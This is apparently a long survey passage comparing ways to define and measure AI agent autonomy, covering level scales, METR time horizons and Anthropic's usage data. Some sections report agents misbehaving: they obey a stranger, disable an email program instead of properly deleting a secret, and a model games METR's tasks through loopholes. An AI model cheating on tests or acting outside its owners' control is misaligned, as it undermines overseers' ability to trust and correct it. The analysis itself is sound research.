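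Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts and tools in one environment. If the developer gave the agent a tool for changing a database, or moved it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, the certificate would need renewing. In this respect the certificate resembles the operational design domain of a driving feature, but it does not have to list the agent's tasks, which is a large omission for an agent that accepts almost any request.

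Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, T, the evaluator repeats the tasks with more and more help from a user, starting with simple approvals, until the agent reaches T on all of them. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed. The table gives invented results for the agent that maintains a web shop.

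| Task | Success alone | With approvals | With advice as well | Level if T is 90% | Level if T is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the shop | 96% | 97% | 98% | 5 | 5 |
| Refund customers | 70% | 92% | 97% | 4 | 3 |
| Both tasks | | | | 4 | 3 |

The agent and its design are the same in every row, but its level ranges from 3 to 5, depending on the task and the threshold. This doesn't fit well with the claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, because adding a harder task to the test would lower the agent's level without changing its design. The test also doesn't distinguish an agent that needs help from one that is built to ask for it. An agent that could repair the shop by itself but has to wait for approval would fail the first round, because nobody is there to give approval.

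### Ability and breadth

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system's ability and autonomy on separate scales. The ability scale covers how well a system performs and whether its abilities are narrow or general. A "Competent" general system, for example, does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT one level lower, as "Emerging". It was already Competent at short essays and simple programming, but not at most other tasks. They recommended that developers document such mixtures, and left open which tasks should count and how many a system must pass.

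The autonomy scale describes how a person uses AI, from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. More ability "unlocks" higher levels, but people may still prefer a lower one. A driving instructor, for example, would want a less automated car even if cars that drive themselves everywhere were common. In Morris and colleagues' examples, reading a sign with a translation app is level 1, and relying on a language model to summarise documents is level 2. If a traveller uses the same model for both, the level changes with the task. Morris and colleagues come close to accepting the relativity thesis when they say they expect general systems to have uneven abilities, which may unlock higher autonomy for some tasks than for others.

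Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the driving levels to machines in general and illustrates each level with a different one:

- Level 0: a factory arm that repeats fixed motions even if the part is missing.
- Level 1: a grammar checker that suggests corrections.
- Level 2: a robot vacuum that cleans alone but needs help with new obstacles.
- Level 3: a surgical robot that closes a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.
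- Level 4: a warehouse robot that works inside a fence and that supervisors can override.
- Level 5: a digital agronomist that runs a farm from planting to harvest.

The job and the surroundings change along with the machine, so it is hard to tell which change raises the level. Mirsky's main example, the guide dog, suggests that a single level would not be enough even for one animal. On one walk, the same dog could refuse an order to cross a dangerous road, which is disobedience at level 2, and pull its handler away from an obstacle, which is disobedience at level 3.

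*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to define and evaluate agents, compares several autonomy scales. One scale, from *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), starts with a system that automates a single task, then moves to one that automates a range of tasks, one that automates most tasks, and finally one that performs all tasks without oversight.

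This scale rises with both the number of tasks an agent can do and its independence from people, but one can increase without the other. A program that has sorted a company's post for years without supervision stays near the bottom because it does only one task. An assistant that can attempt almost any office job but needs approval for every step has no obvious place on the scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the scale from the driving levels, where "all tasks" means all the parts of driving, but the phrase has no such limit for a general-purpose agent. They also rate generality separately, so breadth counts twice in their full description of an agent.

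| Scale | What the level describes | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The user collaborates | The user advises | The user can only watch or switch it off |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role in an activity | The AI is a consultant | The AI is a collaborator | The AI is fully autonomous |
| Mirsky | How far the machine decides without a person | It does well-defined sub-tasks alone | It also decides when to hand over | It works alone in all conditions |
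| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The number of tasks and the amount of oversight | It does a range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | It does most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions | It does all tasks without oversight |

"Level 3" therefore means little without the name of the scale. The scales also use the word "consultant" differently, since Morris and colleagues apply it to the AI and Feng and colleagues apply it to the user.

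### Six agents at level 2

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), including Mirsky, applied Mirsky's scale to working agents. They set up six agents in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Four ran the model Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, memory and email account, and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with the agents and trying to break them.

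Shapira and colleagues put the agents at level 2. The agents could send email, run commands and manage files by themselves, but they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. Level 3 requires an agent to watch for its own limits and hand over in time, so an agent that gets stuck and waits doesn't qualify. One agent, asked to keep a secret, had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its email program and never properly checked that the secret was gone.

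Other behaviour fits level 2 less well. The agents answered routine email themselves and referred suspicious or unusual messages to their owners, much as Mirsky's surgical robot calls for the surgeon. One agent set up an email service over several hours, comparing providers and correcting its own wrong assumptions. At the other extreme, the agents mostly asked for detailed instructions, and one did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may partly explain this.

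The rating is defensible if it means the highest level that the agents reached reliably across all their work. But an owner who knew only that an agent was at level 2 could not have predicted that it would pass on odd emails sensibly but handle a secret badly. The level also doesn't measure how much freedom an agent has. These agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions, and some were at times autonomous from their owners while obeying a stranger.

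### Sorting products and applications

Some people use levels to sort large numbers of agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market at the end of 2025, includes only systems with at least "intermediate autonomy". It takes this term from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, where it is level 3, and matches it to Feng's level 2. An agent qualifies if it can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself and works from a general description of the task instead of step-by-step instructions.

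These criteria measure different things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level depends on the agent performing the majority of tasks independently, Feng's depends on how it shares work with its user, and the practical test depends on a short run of actions. An agent that only books meetings could easily pass the practical test and still be unable to do most tasks. The difference matters little for drawing up a list of products, because three tool calls give the compilers the clear cut-off they need. It would matter more if a buyer took inclusion as evidence that a product could do most of an office's work.

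*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, also adopts Feng's levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but Feng and colleagues give a reason not to rely on the level alone. An agent that can earn money by itself and one that can do so once its user clicks "approve" are at different levels but pose similar risks.

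Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, developed a scheme for ExxonMobil that gives each AI application two levels from 1 to 5, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows it to do. They used it to limit an already deployed data-engineering agent to less autonomy than its high capability level would have permitted. The allowed level depends on the application's surroundings, including whether people can undo its mistakes. Under the scheme, changes saved to a code repository count as reversible, but control commands sent to a chemical plant do not.

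The capability level is still one number for the whole system, and it limits the level of autonomy the system is allowed. A system at the lowest capability level may act only when a person calls on it. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may get greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope. That seems right but is hard to reconcile with the limit. For example, a simple program that closes a valve when a tank is full needs very little capability, but it has to act without being called on, or the plant would flood.

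### The word in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which, according to the law's preamble, means some degree of independence from human involvement. Stated in terms of task and situation, the condition could be that the system performs at least one function without a person, in the conditions its makers intended. Almost any machine meets this condition, including a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat falls outside the definition because of a separate requirement, that the system infer how to produce its outputs instead of only following rules that people wrote. The vagueness of "autonomy" therefore matters little in this definition.

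It could matter more in Annex XIII, which lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk. These include the model's "level of autonomy", the number of tasks it can do without further training, its ability to learn new ones and the tools it can use. Since the tasks and tools are listed separately, autonomy presumably means something else. But a model cannot act until a harness runs it, and the harness may require approval for every step or for none.

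A level of autonomy could usefully be defined as the share of a stated set of tasks that the model completes without help in a stated harness. Two laboratories could then compare their results. Without a stated harness, one laboratory might let the model retry failed steps while the other stops it at the first error, and they could report different levels of autonomy for the same model.

### The case against full autonomy

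In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting fully autonomous agents without naming a task at which the agents would be autonomous. They sort agents by how much control the model has over what a program does. At the lower levels, the model chooses between paths or tools that people have written. A multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond constraints that people set in advance.

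Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products and research on agents and compared the benefits and risks at each level of autonomy. Some benefits grow with autonomy, such as the amount of help an agent can give. But errors can compound over many steps, an attacker who hijacks an agent can use it to obtain private data, and people may trust it too much. They conclude that risks grow as users give up control. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code might override any remaining control, so they prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control.

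Taken literally, their definition is broad. The OpenClaw agents had unrestricted use of their tools and sometimes wrote and ran their own scripts, which would seem to put them at the top of Mitchell's scale, even though Shapira and colleagues placed them at level 2 of Mirsky's. If the task and situation are named, the prohibition could instead mean that nobody should let an agent write and run code where it could stop people from correcting it or shutting it down. This version would allow code-writing agents in a well-sealed test environment. Feng and colleagues make a similar exception for their level 5, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept full autonomy only if a system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned.

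Mitchell and colleagues could reply that naming a task gives too little protection, because an agent can use code to do almost any other task. An agent that may write code to repair a shop can also write code to copy the customer database. This is a good reason to define the danger by missing constraints instead of a list of jobs. The reply also shows that their argument is mainly about self-directedness, since an agent could lack constraints and still be bad at its work. The situation still matters, because a constraint protects people only if it holds where the agent is running.

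*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reaches almost the same conclusion as Mitchell and colleagues but would prohibit different machines. It uses a scale with three levels: achieving set objectives, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing one's own objectives. Fully autonomous AI is at the third level and lacks responsible human oversight. An unconstrained agent that writes code only to achieve its user's goal would therefore be fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition but not by this one. An unsupervised agent that chose its own goals but could use only a fixed set of tools would be fully autonomous only by Adewumi and colleagues' definition.

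Adewumi and colleagues call autonomy "a relative term", meaning that it can be high or low. But their argument also depends on the task. They think that second-level autonomous weapons without responsible human oversight are enough to threaten humanity's existence. If they are right, banning only the third level would not cover one of the dangers that worry them most.

### What a single level is good for

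Zheng and colleagues defend simple levels on practical grounds. In a large company, lawyers and risk specialists review AI applications alongside engineers, and reviewers may misapply or ignore a scheme that is too complicated. The scheme therefore has five levels with informal names such as "eyes on" and "mind off". A reviewer can remember that "eyes on" means somebody has to supervise the agent, and can ask who that will be. Zheng and colleagues also avoid tying levels to particular benchmarks, because benchmarks go out of date quickly.

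Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that without gradations, regulators might apply the same standard to very different agents. Some agents would then face needless barriers, while others would get too little oversight. A crude scale may avoid the worst of these problems even if it rates some agents wrongly.

A level can also serve as a default. A company might decide that every new agent starts at Feng's level 2 and moves up only when somebody makes a case for a higher level on a particular task. The default is useful even before anyone knows what tasks people will give the agent.

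This works better for permission than for ability. Let f(t, c) be the level of freedom an agent has for task t in conditions c, and let a(t, c) be the level at which it can do that task reliably. A ceiling F on its freedom, and a rating A that promises at least that much ability, are correct if, for every t and c:

f(t, c) ≤ F

a(t, c) ≥ A

A developer can often enforce the ceiling without knowing the tasks, for instance by making the harness ask for approval before the agent changes anything. The promise about ability requires evidence for every task, and a single task the agent cannot do lowers A to the bottom of the scale. Autonomy certificates state a maximum level, so they are a more promising use of a single number than a claim that an agent "works at level 4".

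A low ceiling also has a drawback. If the web-shop agent has to ask before every change, its owner will receive dozens of requests about trivial ones. Feng and colleagues worry that users who lose interest will approve actions without looking at them. The owner would then be an approver in name only, but the agent's certificate would still show the same level.

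## Measuring what an AI agent can do alone, task by task

A company that wants to hand work to an AI agent needs to know how often the agent will finish each kind of job without help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looks for the longest tasks a model can complete at a chosen success rate, with length measured by the time a skilled person takes. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) instead measures tasks by complexity, counted in steps, and looks for the most complex ones an agent can complete.

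### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives as a reason for using length that agents often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. METR also found that the time experts take on a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

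To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate or the time a quality check took, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

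METR then tries the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable harness. It runs the resulting agent six times on each of the test tasks, more than a hundred in all. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from almost certain success on very short tasks to almost certain failure on very long ones. If t is the human time for a task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b is the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

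p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance is one half. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from four to eight.

On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. These two values imply a b of about 0.58, from which one can calculate the rest of the curve.

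| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

A user who can easily discard bad work might give this model a task that would take a person all afternoon, but one who needs it to succeed nine times in ten would have to limit it to tasks that take a person up to about seven minutes. The value for 99 per cent is only calculated from the fitted curve. METR doesn't report horizons at that level, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could change the result.

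Even the 50 per cent horizon is uncertain. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new values generally lay within the old confidence intervals, but such intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the enlarged set, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

An agent may succeed every time on some tasks at its 50 per cent horizon and fail every time on others of the same length. METR's example is a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with this horizon could therefore be reliable for two-hour work if a user's jobs resembled the first group, but useless if they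 resembled the second.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to be the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and the horizon doesn't measure how long they run in practice. Many short tasks also don't count as one long task. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could solve them at the same time.

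### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Equal increases on METR's scale may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but increases at a nearly steady rate elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agent that copes with five-minute tasks may also be almost as good at 25-minute ones.

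METR's calculation also treats each human time as exactly known, even if it comes from a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calculated how this uncertainty affects the horizons. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The measure therefore seems better at showing how fast models are improving than which jobs a particular model can do.

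Estimates of the longest horizons are the least reliable, because METR has few tasks left that the best models cannot do. METR (2026) explained in March that the results have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had a smaller effect on older ones. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured with this set of tasks.

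### Counting steps

Wang and colleagues take a record of everything an agent did and group the actions into steps that each have a purpose, then group those into larger steps. Several clicks might form the step "switch between colour themes", for example, which belongs to the larger step "edit layout and theme". Wang and colleagues object to measuring a task by how long people take, because that depends on their abilities as well as the task's difficulty. They also reject counting individual actions, since one agent may need twenty clicks to do what another does with a single command.

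They treat steps of every size as tasks. The complexity of a task v is the number of finest steps it contains:

complexity(v) = |G ∩ Desc(v)|

Here G is the set of finest steps in the whole record, and Desc(v) is the set of steps that belong to v. SR(k), the success rate at level k, is the share of tasks with complexity k that the agent completed. Wang and colleagues choose a threshold H, such as 80 per cent, and define the agent's autonomy as the highest level at which it reaches that threshold:

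Autonomy = max {k | SR(k) ≥ H}

The examples range from opening a section of an online dictionary (level 1) to implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm (level 14). The order is less convincing in between. Looking for instructions in a model's README file is at level 8 and writing functions to load and prepare three datasets is at level 4, though most programmers would probably find the README task easier.

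To check the ordering, Wang and colleagues gave a language model pairs of task descriptions from neighbouring levels and asked whether the higher-level task was more complex. The answer was yes in 82.6 per cent of the comparisons, whereas guessing would give about 50 per cent. The levels therefore seem to track complexity as a language model rates it, though imperfectly.

Wang and colleagues also conclude from this check that tasks at the same level are about equally complex, which doesn't follow. A man picked at random will usually be taller than a woman picked at random, but men still differ a good deal in height. Tasks at level 6 could likewise differ widely in complexity even if most of them were more complex than most tasks at level 5.

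### When success rises again at a higher level

The formula for autonomy gives the highest level that reaches the threshold, regardless of the results at lower levels. The table shows invented results for an agent with H set at 80 per cent.

| Complexity k | Tasks attempted | Tasks completed | SR(k) | Reaches 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 48 | 96% | Yes |
| 2 | 50 | 46 | 92% | Yes |
| 3 | 50 | 43 | 86% | Yes |
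| 4 | 40 | 28 | 70% | No |
| 5 | 25 | 19 | 76% | No |
| 6 | 12 | 10 | 83% | Yes |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | 60% | No |

By the formula, this agent's autonomy is 6. A manager who knew only that number would reasonably give it any task up to level 6, and it would then fail 30 per cent of the tasks at level 4 and 24 per cent of those at level 5. A safer formula would require the agent to reach the threshold at every level up to k:

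max {k | SR(j) ≥ H for every j ≤ k}

The agent's autonomy is then 3.

The success at level 6 may be luck. An agent with a true success rate of 70 per cent has about a one in four chance of completing at least ten of twelve tasks. In their verbal definition, Wang and colleagues require the agent to exceed the threshold "with statistical confidence". That condition would rule out this result, but their formula omits it.

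Larger samples would not always remove the problem, because some tasks with few steps are hard for agents. Wang and colleagues found that agents struggled to find information and to coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks. A six-step task of routine programming could well be easier for an agent than a four-step task that involves getting an answer from a colleague.

METR's method has the opposite weakness. A falling logistic curve can't rise again, so it smooths over any range of task lengths where the agent does unexpectedly badly. The horizon would lie somewhere in the middle, and a user would have to look at the results for individual tasks to find the weak range.

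Wang and colleagues suggest splitting tasks that are too complex for an agent. An agent that can't reliably implement a whole learning algorithm may be able to write one of its loops. But suppose a task has five parts and the agent completes each 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If nobody checks the parts, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Splitting works much better if a person corrects each part before the agent starts the next, but then the agent isn't doing the whole task alone.

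### What counts as success

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. METR published three estimates of the model's 50 per cent horizon. Under its normal rule, the horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). That is about 24 times as long, and far beyond the range in which METR trusts its test.

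The two scoring rules in effect define different tasks. The stricter rule requires the model to do the work by permitted means, while the looser one requires only a pass. Most users want the work done, so the lower figure is more useful to them, although it may be too low because a model that took a shortcut might otherwise have succeeded by permitted means. The higher figure depends heavily on how many loopholes METR's tasks contain. Someone deciding how closely to watch the model would also want to know how often it cheats, which neither horizon shows.

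### The harness

The same model can also get different scores in different harnesses. A model might complete 60 per cent of an evaluator's tasks in the standard harness that the evaluator uses for every company's models, and 90 per cent of the same tasks in a harness that the model's developer built to help it keep track of long tasks.

The standard harness gives the fairer comparison with other companies' models, but a customer who will use the developer's harness may learn more from the higher score obtained with it. Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model, so in a statement of the form "M is autonomous from Y for task T", M has to be the model together with its harness.

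METR chooses a harness for each model, which reduces the risk that a clumsy harness will hide what a model can do. But a difference between two models may then come partly from their harnesses. Wang and colleagues had similar trouble making comparisons because benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) use different harnesses and models. On the few coding benchmarks that allowed a fair comparison, agents using the OpenHands harness did better than those using SWE-agent, especially on tasks of medium complexity. They caution that this may not hold at other levels of complexity.

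### Different kinds of work

METR's main set of tasks comes mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer, with a method that needs less detailed data. METR warns that much of this data is weaker than in the original study. It found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude (three would be the difference between about half a minute and eight hours).

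Most tests of agents would miss such differences because they cover so little of the work people do. Wang and colleagues examined 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and had a language model match a sample of 10,288 to the fields and skills in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. In a check of 90 tasks, two people and the language model agreed about 90 per cent of the time. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 per cent of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4 per cent of the tasks, although 88 per cent of its work is digital, and legal work accounted for 0.3 per cent.

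Where agents did have tests to take, their success varied by domain and skill:

- In software engineering, where they performed best, success still fell sharply as complexity rose.
- They showed greater autonomy in design.
- They were better at mental processes, such as reasoning, and at producing work than at finding information or dealing with other people.

Few tasks outside computing, business and office work had a complexity above 6. A low maximum in any other field may therefore mean only that nobody had tested agents on harder tasks there.

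OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, gives newer results for agents doing real work for the company's research staff. The agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent. The table shows how success varied by kind of work. Its figures for answering questions and building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

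| Kind of work | Completed by the agent alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The success rate was 11 percentage points lower for four-to-eight-hour tasks than for two-to-four-hour tasks, but 54 points lower for writing code for finished models than for monitoring training. The comparison is rough because the kinds of work may also differ in length. Success also varied across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

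OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The figures understate the agents' improvement if staff began to assign harder work, and overstate it if staff learned not to assign work that agents do badly.

METR has also begun to test work that is difficult to score automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its newest evaluations of public models, published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are still improving quickly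 at work that a program can check, such as coding, so a time horizon measured on that work may increasingly overstate what they can do when success depends on judgment.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the overstatement is already large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates from company data that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

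Part of this gap probably arises because METR times people who are new to a task. Naam notes that an expert in the field might finish it up to ten times faster, which would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. The estimates may account for some of that, since the horizons for newer models come from a general index of capability instead of tests on METR's tasks. Much of the rest may be due to the messiness of real work.

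### Tests and the user's own work

METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and require no knowledge of earlier conversations or a company's code. METR therefore compares a two-hour task with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. In its original research, agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, which can pass code that is hard for other people to change.

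Both measures describe self-sufficiency under conditions that researchers arranged, not self-directedness. An agent with a ten-hour horizon in METR's tests, where nobody stops it, may then work for a bank that makes it ask permission before every change. The horizon differs in this way from neglect tolerance, which depends on how long an operator can ignore a robot at work.

Neither measure distinguishes harmless failures from harmful ones. An agent that gives up and reports that it is stuck scores zero for the task, and so does one that deletes the wrong files. In a test environment the difference does no damage, but the owner of a web shop would much prefer the first agent.

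The owner could learn more by running the agent on fifty past jobs from her own shop, in a copy of the site, with the harness and permissions she intends to use. If it completed 46 of them properly, its success rate would be 92 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 81 to 97. She could then sort the jobs by kind before deciding whether to combine them into one score. If the four failures were spread across all her work, she might check the agent's work occasionally, but if all four were refunds, she could leave the repairs to the agent and issue the refunds herself.

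## How much freedom people give AI agents in practice

When the owner of the web shop handles refunds herself, she is deciding how much freedom to give her agent (its self-directedness). Testing what the agent can do alone (its self-sufficiency) helps her decide, but the choice is still hers. Researchers have begun to study how people make this decision at work, mostly using the records of companies that sell agents.

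### Anthropic's records

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses "autonomy" loosely to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. In a footnote, Anthropic calls autonomy "an emergent characteristic of a deployment" rather than a fixed property of a model or system. It depends on the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed. On this view, it is a mistake to ask how autonomous Claude is without asking who is using it and in which product.

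The study uses two sets of records. The first covers interactive sessions in Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a job from start to finish, though nearly all the work is programming. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the service that lets other companies build products on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. These calls cover many more kinds of work, but Anthropic cannot reliably link them into sessions.

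In Claude Code, Anthropic timed each *turn*, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the fall was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people came back from holiday to more narrowly defined work.

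Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 did it in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic explains both changes as a shift in how people supervise, from approving or refusing each action to watching the agent work and interrupting it when needed.

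This explanation is plausible, but the figures don't show that individual users changed their minds. The data on auto-approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, while more cautious people may have used it less or stopped using it.

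In the sample of tool calls, people were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and Anthropic thinks complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users. Claude judged whether a person was involved. When Anthropic's staff checked, Claude was nearly always right when it found that nobody was involved, but it sometimes detected a person who wasn't there, so the true figures are probably lower.

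Anthropic also had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are only useful for comparing actions, but they suggest that Claude had much more freedom in some jobs than in others.

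### What the user contributes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished). They made about 20 per cent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

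Claude Code could therefore be mostly autonomous in execution but not in planning within the same session. Claude also did more between instructions when it made more of the decisions. It took about eight actions per instruction when the user made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

Agents also did more per instruction when the user knew more about the task. Claude rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, judging by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify and who corrected whom. An instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Expertise here is specific to the task. In Anthropic's examples, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language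 Rust is a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python is an expert if she can specify exactly which rules a Python script must enforce when reconciling accounts.

Much of the raw difference between novices and experts seems to have other causes. When Anthropic compared sessions while allowing for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the family of model, each step up in expertise went with 9 per cent more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to

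1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41

or about 41 per cent more actions, whereas the raw figures differ by 140 per cent.

An agent's autonomy depends partly on its user. The same agent, fixing the same fault in a web shop, has more freedom with a user who switches on auto-approval than with one who approves every command. One therefore has to know which user is meant, and how well that person understands the task, before describing an agent as autonomous from "its user".

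More actions per instruction don't always mean more autonomy. The accountant who lists her rules has already made decisions that the agent would otherwise have had to make itself or ask her about, so it may run for longer because she helped it more at the start. A novice who types "fix my accounts" leaves far more to the agent, even if it stops after five actions to ask a question. Counting actions measures how long the agent went without further help, but the decision classifier is a better guide to how much it was left to decide.

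### Other studies of agents at work

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers, provides a partly independent check on these figures. It collected almost 18,000 sessions, recorded between January and September 2026, from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69 per cent of the sessions used Claude Code. The table compares the results for Claude Code.

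| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
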